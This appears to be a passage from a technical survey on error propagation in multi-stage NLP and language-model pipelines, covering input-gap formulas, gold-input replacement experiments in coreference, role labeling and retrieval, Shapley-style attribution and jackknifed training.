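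Perfect recognition would gain 13.5 points over these two phases, rather than the recognizer's whole error rate of 21.2 points, because 77 of the misrecognized utterances would fail at analysis anyway. Assuming independence would overstate the gain at 17.8 points, because it sets h equal to the analyzer's overall accuracy of 0.840.

The formula also shows why the best of several systems can have the widest gap, as in *Title2Event*. If two extractors get nothing right after an upstream error, the better one has the wider gap because its h is higher.

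The value of r does not affect the gap at all, although it is the easiest of the downstream figures to get from a running system. Logs show how often the later stage succeeds after an upstream success (r) and after an upstream failure (s). It is tempting to read the difference between the two as the damage done by upstream errors, but it has two parts:

r − s = (r − h) + (h − s)

The first part is shared difficulty and the second is propagation. In the example above, shared difficulty accounts for 0.258 of the 0.895 total and propagation for the other 0.637, so more than a quarter of the apparent damage would remain if recognition were perfect.

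*π-CoT* (2025) gives a recent example of this problem. The method turns a question into a query in the logic language Prolog and fills in the facts from retrieved passages. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several passages, queries used a relation that was missing from the stored facts in 56% of cases when retrieval had missed a needed passage, compared with 12% when it had not. The paper treats this result as a strong association rather than a controlled causal effect, because retrieval does not fail at random. A missing passage could cause a missing fact, but questions that are hard to search for may also be hard to turn into queries.

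### What the formula assumes

The formula applies when each stage is either right or wrong on each item and the score is accuracy. F1 is harder to break down by stage, because false triggers add false positives that correspond to no gold item.

It also assumes that r is the same on gold and predicted input. That is true if a correct upstream output is identical to the gold one, as with a correct transcript. The assumption often fails for retrieval, because a search component can find every page a question needs and also return several useless ones.

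Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on *VELD-QA*, a benchmark of questions about long PDF documents. They tested each model both with the pages that annotators had marked as containing the answer and, separately, with the top three pages from a search component. With the search results, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 81.7% to 74.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 70.5% to 51.7%. For the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, the loss was small when the search had found all the marked pages and much larger when it had missed some, which roughly matches the formula. The Gemini models lost a lot even when the search had found every marked page, and they often cited the right page but took a wrong value from it. Their search component found more of the marked pages than the one used with the Claude models, so worse search doesn't explain their loss.

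For such systems the formula needs another term. If r′ is the accuracy when the upstream output contains everything necessary plus some clutter, then

Input gap = a(r − r′) + (1 − a)(h − s)

Better retrieval would shrink only the second term, so a team that attributed Gemini 2.5 Flash's whole gap to missed pages would work on the wrong component.

### When the later stage recovers

Setting s to 0 is reasonable for an extractor that receives no trigger, but it was a little harsh for the Swedish translator. The judges normally rejected a transcript that had "a" in place of "the", and some transcripts with such small errors must still have led to usable translations. If a fifth of the misrecognized utterances had done so (s = 0.2), the gap over the first two phases would have been 9.3 points instead of 13.5.

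With language models, s can be so high that the product rule no longer applies. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) ran three small language models behind three search methods on 10,000 questions from each of three datasets. They counted retrieval as successful only if it returned every relevant passage. On FEVER, where the task is to judge whether a claim is true, the keyword search succeeded on 45.6% of claims, yet the three models judged between 70.8% and 75.9% of all claims correctly. Under both the product rule and the chain rule, accuracy could not have exceeded 45.6%.

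Multiplying their figures for how often a model answered after a failed search and how often those answers were right gives s, the share of failed searches after which the model still answered correctly. This share is between 0.48 and 0.71 on FEVER and between 0.12 and 0.18 on Natural Questions, which consists of real search-engine queries and requires an exact match to a reference answer. FEVER has only two possible answers, so a model that guesses is right about half the time, and recovery of this kind is weak evidence of how well a model handles bad input.

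A model may also get the answer from its training or from a passage that the annotators did not mark. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) gives these two reasons for a related result, in which rewriting the retrieved documents removed the answer from many of them but accuracy fell by much less than the share of answers lost.

With a single value of s, a refusal also counts the same as a wrong answer. On Natural Questions with an embedding-based search, the Apertus and Qwen3.5 models had almost the same overall accuracy, 23.9% and 24.3%. But after a failed search, Apertus gave a wrong answer about 81% of the time and Qwen3.5 about 36%, because Qwen3.5 declined to answer about half of these questions. Von Däniken and colleagues define a second score that rewards a model for declining when the search has failed and for answering correctly when it has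 succeeded. Apertus scores 16.4% on it and Qwen3.5 49.6%.

We cannot calculate h from any of these figures; measuring it requires rerunning the failed questions with the right passages. The value of s will change with the upstream component, since different components make different errors. Researchers who want to predict how errors will propagate through a new combination of language-model agents therefore measure how each agent responds to errors planted in its input.

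### The cost of passing on a single answer

Part of the input gap comes from information that the upstream component discards. A parser usually assigns probabilities to many possible structures, but an ordinary pipeline passes on only the most probable one. Bunescu (2008), in *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models*, points out that this structure may be wrong and the correct one may be among those discarded.

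Suppose a parser analyzes the sentence "Norvex discussed the sale with investors" and gives a probability of 0.55 to the reading in which Norvex talked to investors and 0.45 to the reading in which the sale was to investors. The next stage estimates the probability that the investors took part in the discussion, which is 0.6 given the first parse and 0.1 given the second. An ordinary pipeline keeps only the first parse and answers yes. Taking both parses into account gives 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.375, so the better answer is no, and reaching it doesn't require improving either component.

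In general, if x is the sentence, z an upstream output and y a final answer, the pipeline should choose the y that maximizes

Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), summed over all z

The trouble is that the number of possible parses grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, get around this by sampling. They treat the pipeline as a Bayesian network, a set of variables in which each one's probabilities depend on certain others. Each stage is a variable, and it depends on the stages whose output it uses. The algorithm is short:

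1. Put the stages in an order such that each comes after the stages it depends on.
2. At the first stage, draw one output at random according to the stage's own probabilities, instead of taking the most probable one.
3. At each later stage, do the same, using the outputs already drawn as input.
4. Repeat the whole pass many times and return the final answer that came up most often.

They tested sampling on two tasks. For semantic role labeling, a parser fed a role labeler, and they drew 50 samples per sentence. They also ran the role labeler on the 50 best parses, a common alternative to sampling. For textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one passage follows from another, a named-entity tagger fed a parser, which fed the system that made the decision, and they drew 25 samples.

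| Test | Single best | 50 best | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles, news text (F1) | 76.6 | 77.2 | 77.3 |
| Semantic roles, Brown corpus (F1) | 63.4 | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| Textual entailment (accuracy) | 59.1 | – | 60.9 |

The gain on role labeling is larger on the Brown corpus, a collection of general English. Finkel and colleagues attribute this to the parser, which was trained on news text and so made more errors on other text. The entailment gain is less certain, since 1.75 points on 800 test pairs is only 14 pairs.

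Sampling and the list of 50 performed about equally well, so the benefit seems to come from keeping alternatives, however they are chosen. Finkel and colleagues prefer sampling for other reasons. Their parser could derive the same tree in several ways, so its 50 best derivations contained only about half as many different trees. Lists also become unwieldy when a stage depends on several earlier ones, because the number of combinations multiplies.

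These gains are small compared with the loss from using automatic parses. Finkel and colleagues cite a closely related role labeler that scored 91.2 on gold parses and 80.0 on automatic ones. Sampling recovered about 0.7 points on similar news text. The comparison is rough because the parsers differed, but it suggests that most of the gap remains even when the labeler receives alternative parses. Sampling depends on the parser's probabilities, so if the parser gives the right structure almost no probability, that structure will rarely appear in a sample.

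Bunescu's own method passes on the probabilities as weights on the next stage's features. It raised a parser's accuracy from 88.51% to 88.70% with a part-of-speech tagger that was 96.25% accurate. The tagger made few errors, which left little room for improvement, and Bunescu expected larger gains when earlier components were less accurate.

The problem is more severe in pipelines of language models, because a stage often receives only the previous stage's message. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured the loss in accuracy without planting any errors. A four-stage pipeline built on Gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the math problems in MATH-500 when each later stage received only the previous message, and 55.5% when it also received the original problem. The same model solved 79.5% in a single call.

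Much of the loss came from the wording of one instruction. In a three-stage version, one stage had to list the quantities in the problem and the unknown to solve for. Restoring the original problem to the later stages raised Gemma's accuracy by 36.5 points. When the listing stage also had to include the relationships between the quantities, the gain fell to 7.0 points. The first list could be accurate and still omit information the next stage needed, so a high score for the listing stage would not have revealed the omission.

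The effect also depended on which stage was shown the problem again. In a pipeline that lost information between its second and third stages, showing the problem again to the third stage alone raised Gemma's accuracy by 23.5 points, almost as much as showing it to every stage. Showing it only to the second stage, before the loss, lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and on MATH-500 it did some harm to all seven models tested.

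## Experiments that replace predicted input with gold input

The formula for the input gap requires knowing how well the later stages do on difficult items once their input is correct, which can't be determined from logs. An evaluator can measure this by replacing one stage's output with gold labels, rerunning everything after it and seeing how much the final score rises. In the Swedish translation experiment, judges wrote the corrections by hand. But if the test data already has gold labels for the replaced stage, the experiment takes only a second run.

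Researchers usually treat the new score as a ceiling, the best the system could do if the replaced stage were perfect and the later stages stayed the same. This interpretation is sometimes wrong because gold labels can contain information that no upstream component could have produced.

### Replacing one stage after another

In a strict chain, each stage uses only the output of the one before it, so replacing the second stage's output with gold labels makes the first stage irrelevant. An evaluator can replace the output of each stage in turn, starting with the first. Alternatively, the evaluator can test the last stage on gold input and then supply the gold input one stage earlier each time. Both orders produce the same set of scores.

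In *Beyond Rule-based Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction for Process Model Generation*, Neuberger, Ackermann and Jablonski (2023) replaced predicted input with gold input in a pipeline that extracts business procedures from written descriptions. The first stage finds mentions of things such as people, activities and documents, the second groups mentions of the same thing into entities, and the third extracts the relations between them. They tested two relation extractors, one learned from data and one based on hand-written rules.

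| Input to the relation extractor | Learned (F1) | Rule-based (F1) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold entities | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Gold mentions, predicted entities | about 0.62 | about 0.60 | about 0.02 |
| Everything predicted | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Grouping errors lower the learned extractor's score by about 0.20, and errors in finding mentions lower it by another 0.31. Most of its lead over the rules disappears when the grouping is automatic. Part of the loss comes from strict scoring, since a mention missing only a "the" counts as wrong, as does every relation that uses it.

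These losses add up to the total of 0.51 only because each is the difference between neighboring rows. Crediting each stage with the whole gain from making its output gold would give 0.31 to mention detection and 0.51 to grouping, and their sum of 0.82 is more than the total loss. Gold entities consist of gold mentions, so the 0.51 already includes the 0.31.

The order in which predicted inputs are replaced with gold matters more when a stage uses the output of several earlier ones. Suppose an event argument extractor that uses both triggers and entity mentions gets 60 of 100 arguments right on predicted input and 90 when both inputs are gold. Of the 30 arguments gained, 10 needed only a correct trigger, 5 needed only a correct entity, and 15 needed both. Replacing the triggers first gains 10 arguments, and then replacing the entities gains 20 more. In the opposite order, the entities gain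 5 and the triggers 25. The trigger detector can therefore correctly be held responsible for either 10 or 25 of the lost arguments, depending on the order.

The order can also have the opposite effect. If either correction alone would have been enough for those 15 arguments, gold triggers add 25 points when they come first and only 10 when they come second. An evaluator who reports just one order cannot tell these situations apart. Running every combination of gold and predicted input solves this, but the number of combinations doubles with each added stage.

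*Project MOSLA* gives a three-step example in which the speech recognizer depends on utterance boundaries and on a label for the language spoken. For Arabic lessons, the character error rate was 23% with gold boundaries and gold language labels, 28% with gold boundaries and predicted labels, and 34% with both predicted. For Chinese lessons, the rates were 16%, 17% and 31%. Given gold boundaries, the language identifier was wrong for 4% of speaking time in the Arabic lessons and 5% in the Chinese lessons, but its mistakes raised the character error rate by five points in Arabic and one in Chinese. The researchers did not test gold language labels with predicted boundaries, so it is unknown how much the label mistakes add to the error rate when the boundaries are also predicted.

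### Gold mentions in coreference resolution

In coreference resolution, gold input can reveal part of the answer. Stoyanov, Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *Conundrums in Noun Phrase Coreference Resolution*, configured a resolver comparable to the best of its time and ran it on six standard data sets, two from the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) and four from the ACE program. The resolver scores each pair of mentions by how likely they are to refer to the same thing, links the pairs that score above a threshold, and joins the linked mentions into chains.

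They replaced three kinds of information in turn. The first was the named-entity labels, which mark the names of people, places and organizations, and the second was the whole list of mentions. For the third, they kept only the resolver's own mentions that matched a gold mention coreferent with at least one other, and called these anaphoric. The table gives the MUC score, an F1 based on the links needed to join mentions into chains.

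| Input | MUC-6 | MUC-7 | ACE-2 | ACE 2003 | ACE 2004 | ACE 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything predicted | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 62.0 | 67.4 |
| Gold named entities | 69.9 | – | 66.4 | 70.4 | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| Gold mentions | 85.8* | 81.1* | 76.4 | 79.7 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Anaphoric mentions only | 82.2* | 71.9* | 86.6 | 85.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |

*Scores with an asterisk use the resolver's default threshold. The others use a threshold tuned on the training data.

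Gold named entities barely help. Stoyanov and colleagues explain that name taggers were already fairly good and that only 20% to 25% of the decisions involve a proper name. Gold mentions add 10 to 18 points, but the resolver already found about 90% of mentions without them, so this gain doesn't show that the field should work on finding mentions.

Much of the gain comes from the noun phrases that the gold list omits. The MUC annotators marked a noun phrase only if it referred to the same thing as another phrase in the document. Every mention on their list therefore has a partner, and a resolver given the list never has to consider the many phrases that have none. Stoyanov and colleagues object that deciding whether a phrase belongs to a chain is exactly the job of a coreference resolver.

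In their results, the resolver scored 70.4 on MUC-6 at the default threshold when it used its own mentions. Removing the mentions that matched no gold mention raised the score to 82.2, and using the complete list of gold mentions raised it to 85.8. Roughly 12 of the 15 points gained therefore came from removing phrases that belong to no chain, and fewer than four came from adding mentions the resolver had missed or correcting those it had marked inexactly.

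The same leak explains why the researchers could not tune the threshold on the MUC data. When they chose it from the training data, as they had for the other runs, the system put all the mentions in each document into one chain. Their counts show why this scored well. MUC-6 has 4,232 gold mentions in 960 chains across 60 documents. A chain of *n* mentions takes *n* − 1 links, so the true chains take 3,272 links, while one chain per document takes 4,172. The MUC score counts 3,272 of those 4,172 links as correct, so recall is 100%, precision is 78% and F1 is about 88. This useless system would score higher than the real resolver's 85.8, although the comparison is not exact because the resolver's score covers only the test half of the data.

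The ACE annotators also marked mentions that corefer with no other mention. By the same calculation, putting every mention in one chain scores 74 to 78 on the ACE data. The resolver beat this baseline on each of the four data sets, and tuning on the gold mentions worked normally.

The size of the gain also depends on the metric. On ACE-2, gold mentions add 10.4 points to the MUC score. B³ compares the predicted and gold chains of each mention, and it rises by only 0.4 or 2.0 points, depending on how it scores unmatched mentions.

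Stoyanov and colleagues found published coreference scores of 91.5 for one system and 71.3 for another. The first system had perfect information for several subproblems, while the second worked from raw text. They say it is impossible to tell which approach is better. Using gold mentions alone raised their own resolver's score by 17 points on MUC-6, so the difference in input could account for most of the gap between the two systems.

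### Gold parses in semantic role labeling

Most older semantic role labelers relied on a parse of the sentence to find and label each verb's arguments. In *The Necessity of Parsing for Predicate Argument Recognition*, Gildea and Palmer (2002) compared gold and automatic parses. They could do this because PropBank, their role-labeled corpus, uses newspaper sentences that already had hand-checked parses. Their labeler reached 71.1% precision and 64.4% recall with gold parses, but only 57.7% precision and 50.0% recall with automatic ones.

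They then gave the labeler the arguments' locations, so that it only had to name the roles. Accuracy was about 82% with gold parses and 79% with automatic ones. Parsing errors therefore interfered with finding the arguments much more than with naming their roles.

Gildea and Palmer also used gold input in a deliberately unfair comparison. Some researchers at the time thought that full parsing was unnecessary and that a labeler could work from chunks, which are short phrases with no structure connecting them. Gildea and Palmer gave a chunk-based labeler gold chunks and compared it with the labeler that used automatic full parses. The chunk-based labeler did far worse, with a precision of 27.6% and a recall of 22.0%. It did worse even when they counted an argument as correct if its first chunk was right, which raised precision to 49.5% and recall to 35.1%. The result is convincing for this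 kind of chunk-based system because the losing labeler had the better input, though comparisons on unequal input are usually worthless. A more sophisticated chunk-based system might have done better, since theirs could label only single chunks and 60% of the arguments did not correspond to a single chunk.

In *The Importance of Syntactic Parsing and Inference in Semantic Role Labeling*, Punyakanok, Roth and Yih (2008) returned to the question with a stronger system and tested its stages from last to first. The system selects candidate phrases (pruning), decides which candidates are arguments, labels their roles, and then removes contradictions, such as overlapping arguments. They built one version that uses full parses and one that uses only shallow information (chunks and clause boundaries). The scores below are for automatically produced parses and chunks.

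| Gold help | Full parses (F1) | Shallow information (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Argument boundaries | 90.93 | 90.69 |
| Candidates pruned from gold parses | 84.63 | 85.08 |
| None | 76.29 | 71.06 |

Full parsing has a five-point advantage in the last row, although the first two rows suggest that it is a waste of effort. The gold input in those two rows already provided the information that the parse was needed for. In the middle row, the shallow version received candidates from gold full parses, so it still depended on parsing. An evaluator who tested only the later stages, each on clean input, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the system.

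With gold parses throughout, the full version scored 86.81, 10.5 points more than with automatic parses. Part of this gap arises because the gold parses contain information about where arguments begin and end. PropBank's annotators had to attach role labels to phrases in the gold parse, so an argument is almost always a complete phrase there. Punyakanok and colleagues found that 98.7% of the test arguments matched a phrase in the gold parses, compared with 93.8% in the automatic parses. A parser that produced a reasonable but different analysis would lose this advantage.

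### When a better intermediate score gives a worse result

Higher precision and recall in the pruning stage, measured against the gold arguments, did not lead to a higher final score. On automatic input, the shallow version's pruner had 24.7% precision and 94.8% recall, compared with 22.8% and 86.1% for the full-parse version, but the shallow version's final score was 5.2 points lower.

The researchers found that the shallow pruner removed the easy candidates. Those it kept often overlapped and differed by only a word or two, so the next stage had to choose between near-duplicates. The full-parse pruner never returned overlapping candidates. The two versions also differ in their later stages, but they scored within half a point of each other when given identical candidates, so the pruners are the likely cause. F1 counts all wrong candidates equally, though some may be much harder for the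 next stage to reject.

A recent system of language models shows the same pattern. *DRILS* (Etezadi, Darif and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that identifies which written requirements for a car system would need to change after a design decision. Two language models propose affected requirements, and a third, acting as a judge, makes the final selection. An earlier step adds background from the specification to each requirement.

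The two proposers together found 94.5% of the affected requirements without the background step and 91.0% with it. But the judge kept fewer of them without the step, so final recall was 80.0% without it and 87.1% with it. Someone who evaluated the proposers alone would have removed a step that helps the whole system. The researchers suggest that background information improved the explanations that the proposers pass to the judge.

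They tested the value of those explanations with what they call a backward evaluation, which starts with the last component and moves toward the first. They chose this order because error propagation makes it hard to tell in a forward evaluation which component is responsible for the final quality. For the judge, they stored the proposers' output, deleted parts of it and reran only the judge. Without the proposers' reasons, suggested edits and confidence scores, average recall fell from 87.1% to 71.6%. Because the candidates stayed the same, the missing information must have caused the drop.

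This design follows the order of a gold-replacement study but doesn't use gold input, so it gives no upper bound on the judge's performance. Gold candidates would not have helped much, since a list of exactly the affected requirements is already the final answer. The closest figure to an upper bound is the proposers' recall of 91.0%, because the judge can select only from what they propose. The test was also small, with 31 design changes across three systems.

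### Gold passages in retrieval

In a retrieval pipeline, the evaluator replaces the search results with a gold passage, usually one that annotators marked as containing the answer. But a language model may be able to answer from memory, in which case its score with either input is weak evidence of how well it uses a passage. A third run with no passage measures how well the model answers without one.

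*PAIRS* (2025) is a system that decides for each question whether to search. On the questions it chose to answer without searching, its answers exactly matched the reference 50.5% of the time, averaged over six data sets. When the researchers forced it to search for the same questions, the figure rose only to 53.5%. Someone who saw only the second number might credit the search component with a success that came almost entirely from the model's memory. On the questions where the system chose to search, it scored 29.6%, which suggests that the questions a model doesn't know are also hard in other ways.

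The no-passage run can be misleading too. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages, about six points more than with ordinary search results. This gap is better evidence about the model's instructions than about the passages. With search results, the model was told to answer only from the passages, and it did so strictly. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer from memory. The paper notes that the no-passage run needed a different instruction, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

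*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) combines the two controls. It gives small models gold passages and separates the questions they could already answer from those they could not. It concludes that these models often fail to use even the right passage, so better search would do little for them. Averaging over all questions would have hidden part of this failure, because the models already knew some of the answers.

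The second difficulty is that there is seldom just one gold passage. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) replaced a system's search results with two kinds of gold document, one from the question set, TriviaQA, and the other from the language model's original training text.

| Document | F1 (exact match) | Gain over search |
|---|---|---|
| Search result | 58.57 | – |
| Gold document from TriviaQA | 60.61 | 2.04 |
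| Gold document from the model's training text | 68.28 | 9.71 |

The search component is almost perfect by the first standard but accounts for a loss of nearly ten points by the second. The paper's explanation is that a model makes better use of text it has seen before. Whatever the reason, the TriviaQA score was not an upper limit, because a different correct document led to a much higher score.

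A gold passage may not be enough to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, note that passages marked as gold in different data sets range from direct statements of the answer to general background. They propose a stricter test, under which a context is sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

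The test does not require the answer to be true, so it works without a reference answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as an automatic rater, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of the sampled questions in MuSiQue, a data set that includes supporting passages. If that figure is roughly right, a model's errors on MuSiQue's "gold" input are often due to insufficient context rather than to the model.

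Joren and colleagues then sorted the answers of several models from 2024 by whether the context was sufficient. Even with sufficient context, the models gave a noticeable share of wrong answers, which better search alone could not have fixed. The leading models were also right 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Memory alone does not explain all these correct answers, because many remained after the researchers removed the questions each model could answer with no passage. An incomplete passage can supply the piece that a model was missing, and a run with no passage does not detect such cases.

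This study compared different questions instead of replacing the input for the same questions, so the difference between the two groups may be partly because questions that are hard for the earlier stage are also hard for the later one.

Some researchers use the gold passage instead of running a search component. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) trains models to memorize facts and compares them with a model given the gold context, which stands in for a retrieval system with perfect search. According to the paper, modern retrieval systems reportedly come close to that level on its benchmarks. The substitution is reasonable when real retrieval is nearly perfect, but it would have failed for Gemini 2.5 Flash on VELD-QA.

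### Correct answers to the earlier steps

A one-pass model has no intermediate output to replace, but an evaluator can still put the correct answers to earlier steps into its prompt. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models that work with images and video as well as text. They divided ten complex tasks into 46 smaller ones and recorded which depend on which. For example, to explain what caused a traffic situation, a model has to recognize the vehicles and work out how they moved. Annotators wrote a correct answer for each small task, and the researchers drew a wrong one at random from the possible answers.

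The table gives average accuracy on the small tasks that depend on others.

| Type of task | No help | Correct earlier answers | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | about 51% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | about 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | about 28% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

Cognitive tasks rank last when the models rely on their own earlier answers, but second when the models are given correct ones. More than half of the apparent reasoning errors began in an earlier step. On spatial and temporal tasks, about three quarters of the errors remained after the earlier answers were corrected, so the models seem to have difficulty mostly with those tasks themselves.

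Hu and colleagues also measured the contribution of each earlier step, and they did it from both ends. Their S-score is the gain when a step is the first to receive a correct answer, and their N-score is the loss when it is the only one without a correct answer:

S = (score with only this step correct − score with no help) / (1 − score with no help)

N = (score with all steps correct − score with all but this one correct) / score with all steps correct

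Negative values count as zero. In one task, supplying the answer to a single step raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, which gives S = 0.38 / 0.73 = 0.52.

These two scores distinguish the two situations in the example with triggers and entities. A step with a high S and a low N helps a lot by itself, but the model can succeed without it if the other answers are correct. Hu and colleagues found many such steps, especially among the four strongest models. They found almost none with a low S and a high N, which would help only in combination with others. Correcting one step at a time therefore rarely misses an important step on these tasks. That may not hold for pipelines of separate components, where a later stage often can't reconstruct a missing input.

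Supplying gold output for the single most helpful step produced 84% of the gain from supplying it for all steps. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the step by the size of its gain. Choosing the step with the lowest accuracy takes less work but did much worse. On the tasks with the most interdependent steps, the most helpful step gave 76% of the full gain and the least accurate one only 36%. Improving the least accurate component is therefore a poor default, even though it looks like the obvious choice from component scores.

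On cognitive tasks, 10 of the 12 models did better with wrong earlier answers than with no answers. Even a wrong answer indicates which questions to consider and in what form, so some of the gain from correct answers probably comes from this guidance rather than from their correctness. In long sequences of actions, wrong answers eventually helped about as much as right ones. On perception and spatial tasks, however, wrong answers made all 12 models worse.

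The correct answers also had an advantage in form. When they described a location, the researchers drew it on the image as a box or path, but they gave wrong answers only as text. The comparison with no help is therefore between a model that works alone and one that receives both a plan and a marked-up image. This is a useful measure of what assistance can do, but it favors the assisted model more than an ordinary input gap does, where the component receives input of the same form both times.

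### What a gold-input score can and cannot establish

A gold-input score is most reliable when it is low. If a component still fails on correct and complete input, the stage before it is not the cause, and only better components or better labels will help. A small gain from gold input is similarly informative, because gold labels tend to provide too much information. If even they hardly raise the score, as with named entities in coreference resolution, a better upstream component is unlikely to do so. The main exception is when the score improves only if two stages are both corrected.

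Large gains from gold input are harder to interpret because they may include leaked information and they assume a perfect component that nobody can build. Punyakanok and colleagues found a gap of 10.5 points between scores with automatic and gold parses. Combining two systems that used different parsers raised the score from 76.29 to 78.69, less than a quarter of that gap. A score with gold input also does not show how the score would change as the component improves, since the pruning results show that an intermediate improvement can lower it.

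The word "ceiling" is also too strong, because a component could score higher with predicted input than with gold input. In one of Punyakanok and colleagues' tests, the shallow version scored 85.08 with automatic chunks and 84.72 with gold ones. That difference is within the margin of error, but a real one is possible because a component trained on imperfect input may have adapted to it, which would make gold input unfamiliar.

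Retraining the component on gold input avoids that problem but makes the gains harder to interpret. Stoyanov and colleagues retrained their resolver for the runs with gold named entities and gold mentions, so their gains combine the effects of better input and better training data. Such a run estimates how good a system could be if the upstream stage were perfect from the start. To estimate the effect of improving the upstream stage of an existing system, the evaluator has to leave the later stages unchanged.

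## Experiments that give every system the same predicted input

With shared predicted input, the evaluator runs an upstream component once over the test set, saves the output and gives the same file to every downstream system. Any difference in their scores must then come from the downstream systems themselves. Gold input is also the same for every system, but it doesn't show how they handle upstream errors. Running each system behind its own upstream component includes those errors, but each score then depends on both components.

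A single file of predictions contains the errors of only one upstream component, so a thorough evaluator repeats the comparison with several components of different quality. For example, the event triggers that Peng and colleagues released come from strong detectors, so testing on them shows little about how an extractor would perform with triggers from a weak one.

Some systems do not fit this design. Peng and colleagues left Text2Event out of their comparison of gold and predicted triggers because it predicts triggers and arguments together, so they could not control which triggers it used. Providing only the earlier stage's best output also puts methods that use alternatives, such as Finkel and colleagues' sampling of parses, at a disadvantage. Saving several outputs with their probabilities avoids this.

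### A grid of upstream and downstream components

The following scores are invented. D1 and D2 are downstream components. U1 and U2 are upstream components, and U1 is better than U2.

| Input | D1 | D2 | D1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 75 | 70 | +5 |
| From U1 | 60 | 57 | +3 |
| From U2 | 48 | 52 | −4 |

Suppose one paper reports D2 on U1 (57) and another reports D1 on U2 (48). A reader who compares the two papers will conclude that D2 is 9 points better. To see where the 9 points come from, start with D1 on U2 and replace one component at a time:

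| Order of replacement | Due to the downstream component | Due to the upstream component |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream first (48 → 52 → 57) | +4 | +5 |
| Upstream first (48 → 60 → 57) | −3 | +12 |
| Average | +0.5 | +8.5 |

Game theorists call this average over all orders the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it as a way to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. The shares always add up to the total. Here 8.5 of the 9 points come from U1 being better than U2, and half a point comes from the downstream components. A pipeline of three stages with two versions of each has six orders to average over, but eight runs are enough to get all the scores.

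D2's half-point lead is the average of a 4-point lead on U2 and a 3-point deficit on U1, so it does not mean that D2 is slightly better on either input. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing one component depends on the other. When an interaction is large enough to reverse the ranking, which component is better depends on the input. A team that already uses U1 should choose D1. So should a team that can choose both components, since D1 on U1 has the highest score on predicted input. A team that must use U2, or that expects its input to get worse, should choose D2.

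A test can also favor one system even when both receive the same input. D1's developers may have worked with U1's output for years and set D1's thresholds to suit U1's typical errors, while D2 was never adjusted to them. Alternatively, D1 may do worse than D2 on any poor input. The grid doesn't show which explanation is right, because U2 makes both more errors than U1 and different ones. A third upstream component that was about as accurate as U1 but built differently would help. If D1 lost its lead on that component's output, tuning would be the likelier explanation.

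### Training on cleaner input than the system will receive

A more common source of unfairness is the input a component was trained on. Many components are trained on gold input, because the training data already contains it, and then run on predicted input. A parser trained only on correct part-of-speech tags learns to rely on them heavily and does not learn to handle wrong ones.

Running the finished tagger over the training data does not solve the problem. The tagger learned from those same sentences and makes far fewer errors on them than on new text. Researchers therefore use a form of cross-validation that they call jackknifing:

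1. Divide the training data into *n* equal parts.
2. Set one part aside and train a tagger on the rest.
3. Use that tagger to tag the part set aside.
4. Repeat until every part has predicted tags.
5. Train the parser on the predicted tags and the gold parses.
6. Train a final tagger on all the training data and use it for the test set.

Agić and Schluter (2017), in *How (not) to train a dependency parser*, found that about 80% of 70 parsing papers that jackknifed their tags used ten parts, sometimes purely out of tradition. They then tested whether ten was a good choice in 26 languages. Their test sentences carried two sets of predicted tags, one from ordinary taggers, which averaged 94.1% accuracy, and one from taggers designed for languages with few resources, which averaged 71.7%. The table gives the share of words that the parser attached to the right word, averaged over the languages.

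| Tags in the parser's training data | Ordinary test tags | Poor test tags |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 79.7 | 60.6 |
| Jackknifed, ten parts | about 80.6 | about 64.0 |
| Jackknifed, best number of parts | 80.8 | 64.7 |
| From taggers trained on a chosen fraction of the data | 80.8 | 68.6 |
| From the same poor taggers | 76.2 | 75.4 |

With ordinary tags, jackknifing gains about a point, and the number of parts hardly matters. With poor tags, the standard method recovers only a small part of the loss. Even with two parts, each tagger learns from half the data and is right about 92% of the time, so the parser still trains on much cleaner tags than it will receive. Agić and Schluter's own variant trains the taggers on as little as 5% of the data, which lowers their accuracy to about 86%. On poor test tags, 5% was the best setting for 25 of the 26 languages. (The two rows that use the best setting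 are a little optimistic, since the researchers chose it separately for each language according to the resulting score.)

Training on the poor taggers' own output works far better still. This could be because it matches the number of errors more closely or because it matches the kinds of error, and the experiment does not show which.

The top and bottom rows are a real example of the invented grid. Both use the same parsing program, but the version trained on gold tags scores 3.5 points higher than the version trained on poor tags when parsing with ordinary tags, and 14.8 points lower when parsing with poor ones. The gap on poor tags is largest for Persian, where the parser trained on gold tags scores 25.8 and the one trained on poor tags scores 71.9.

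The ranking also depends on whether the test tags are gold. Given gold tags, jackknifed parsers scored at best 83.8, which was 0.7 points below parsers trained on gold tags. On ordinary predicted tags, the jackknifed parsers were 1.1 points ahead. Testing only on gold tags would therefore have favored the parsers that do worse in practice.

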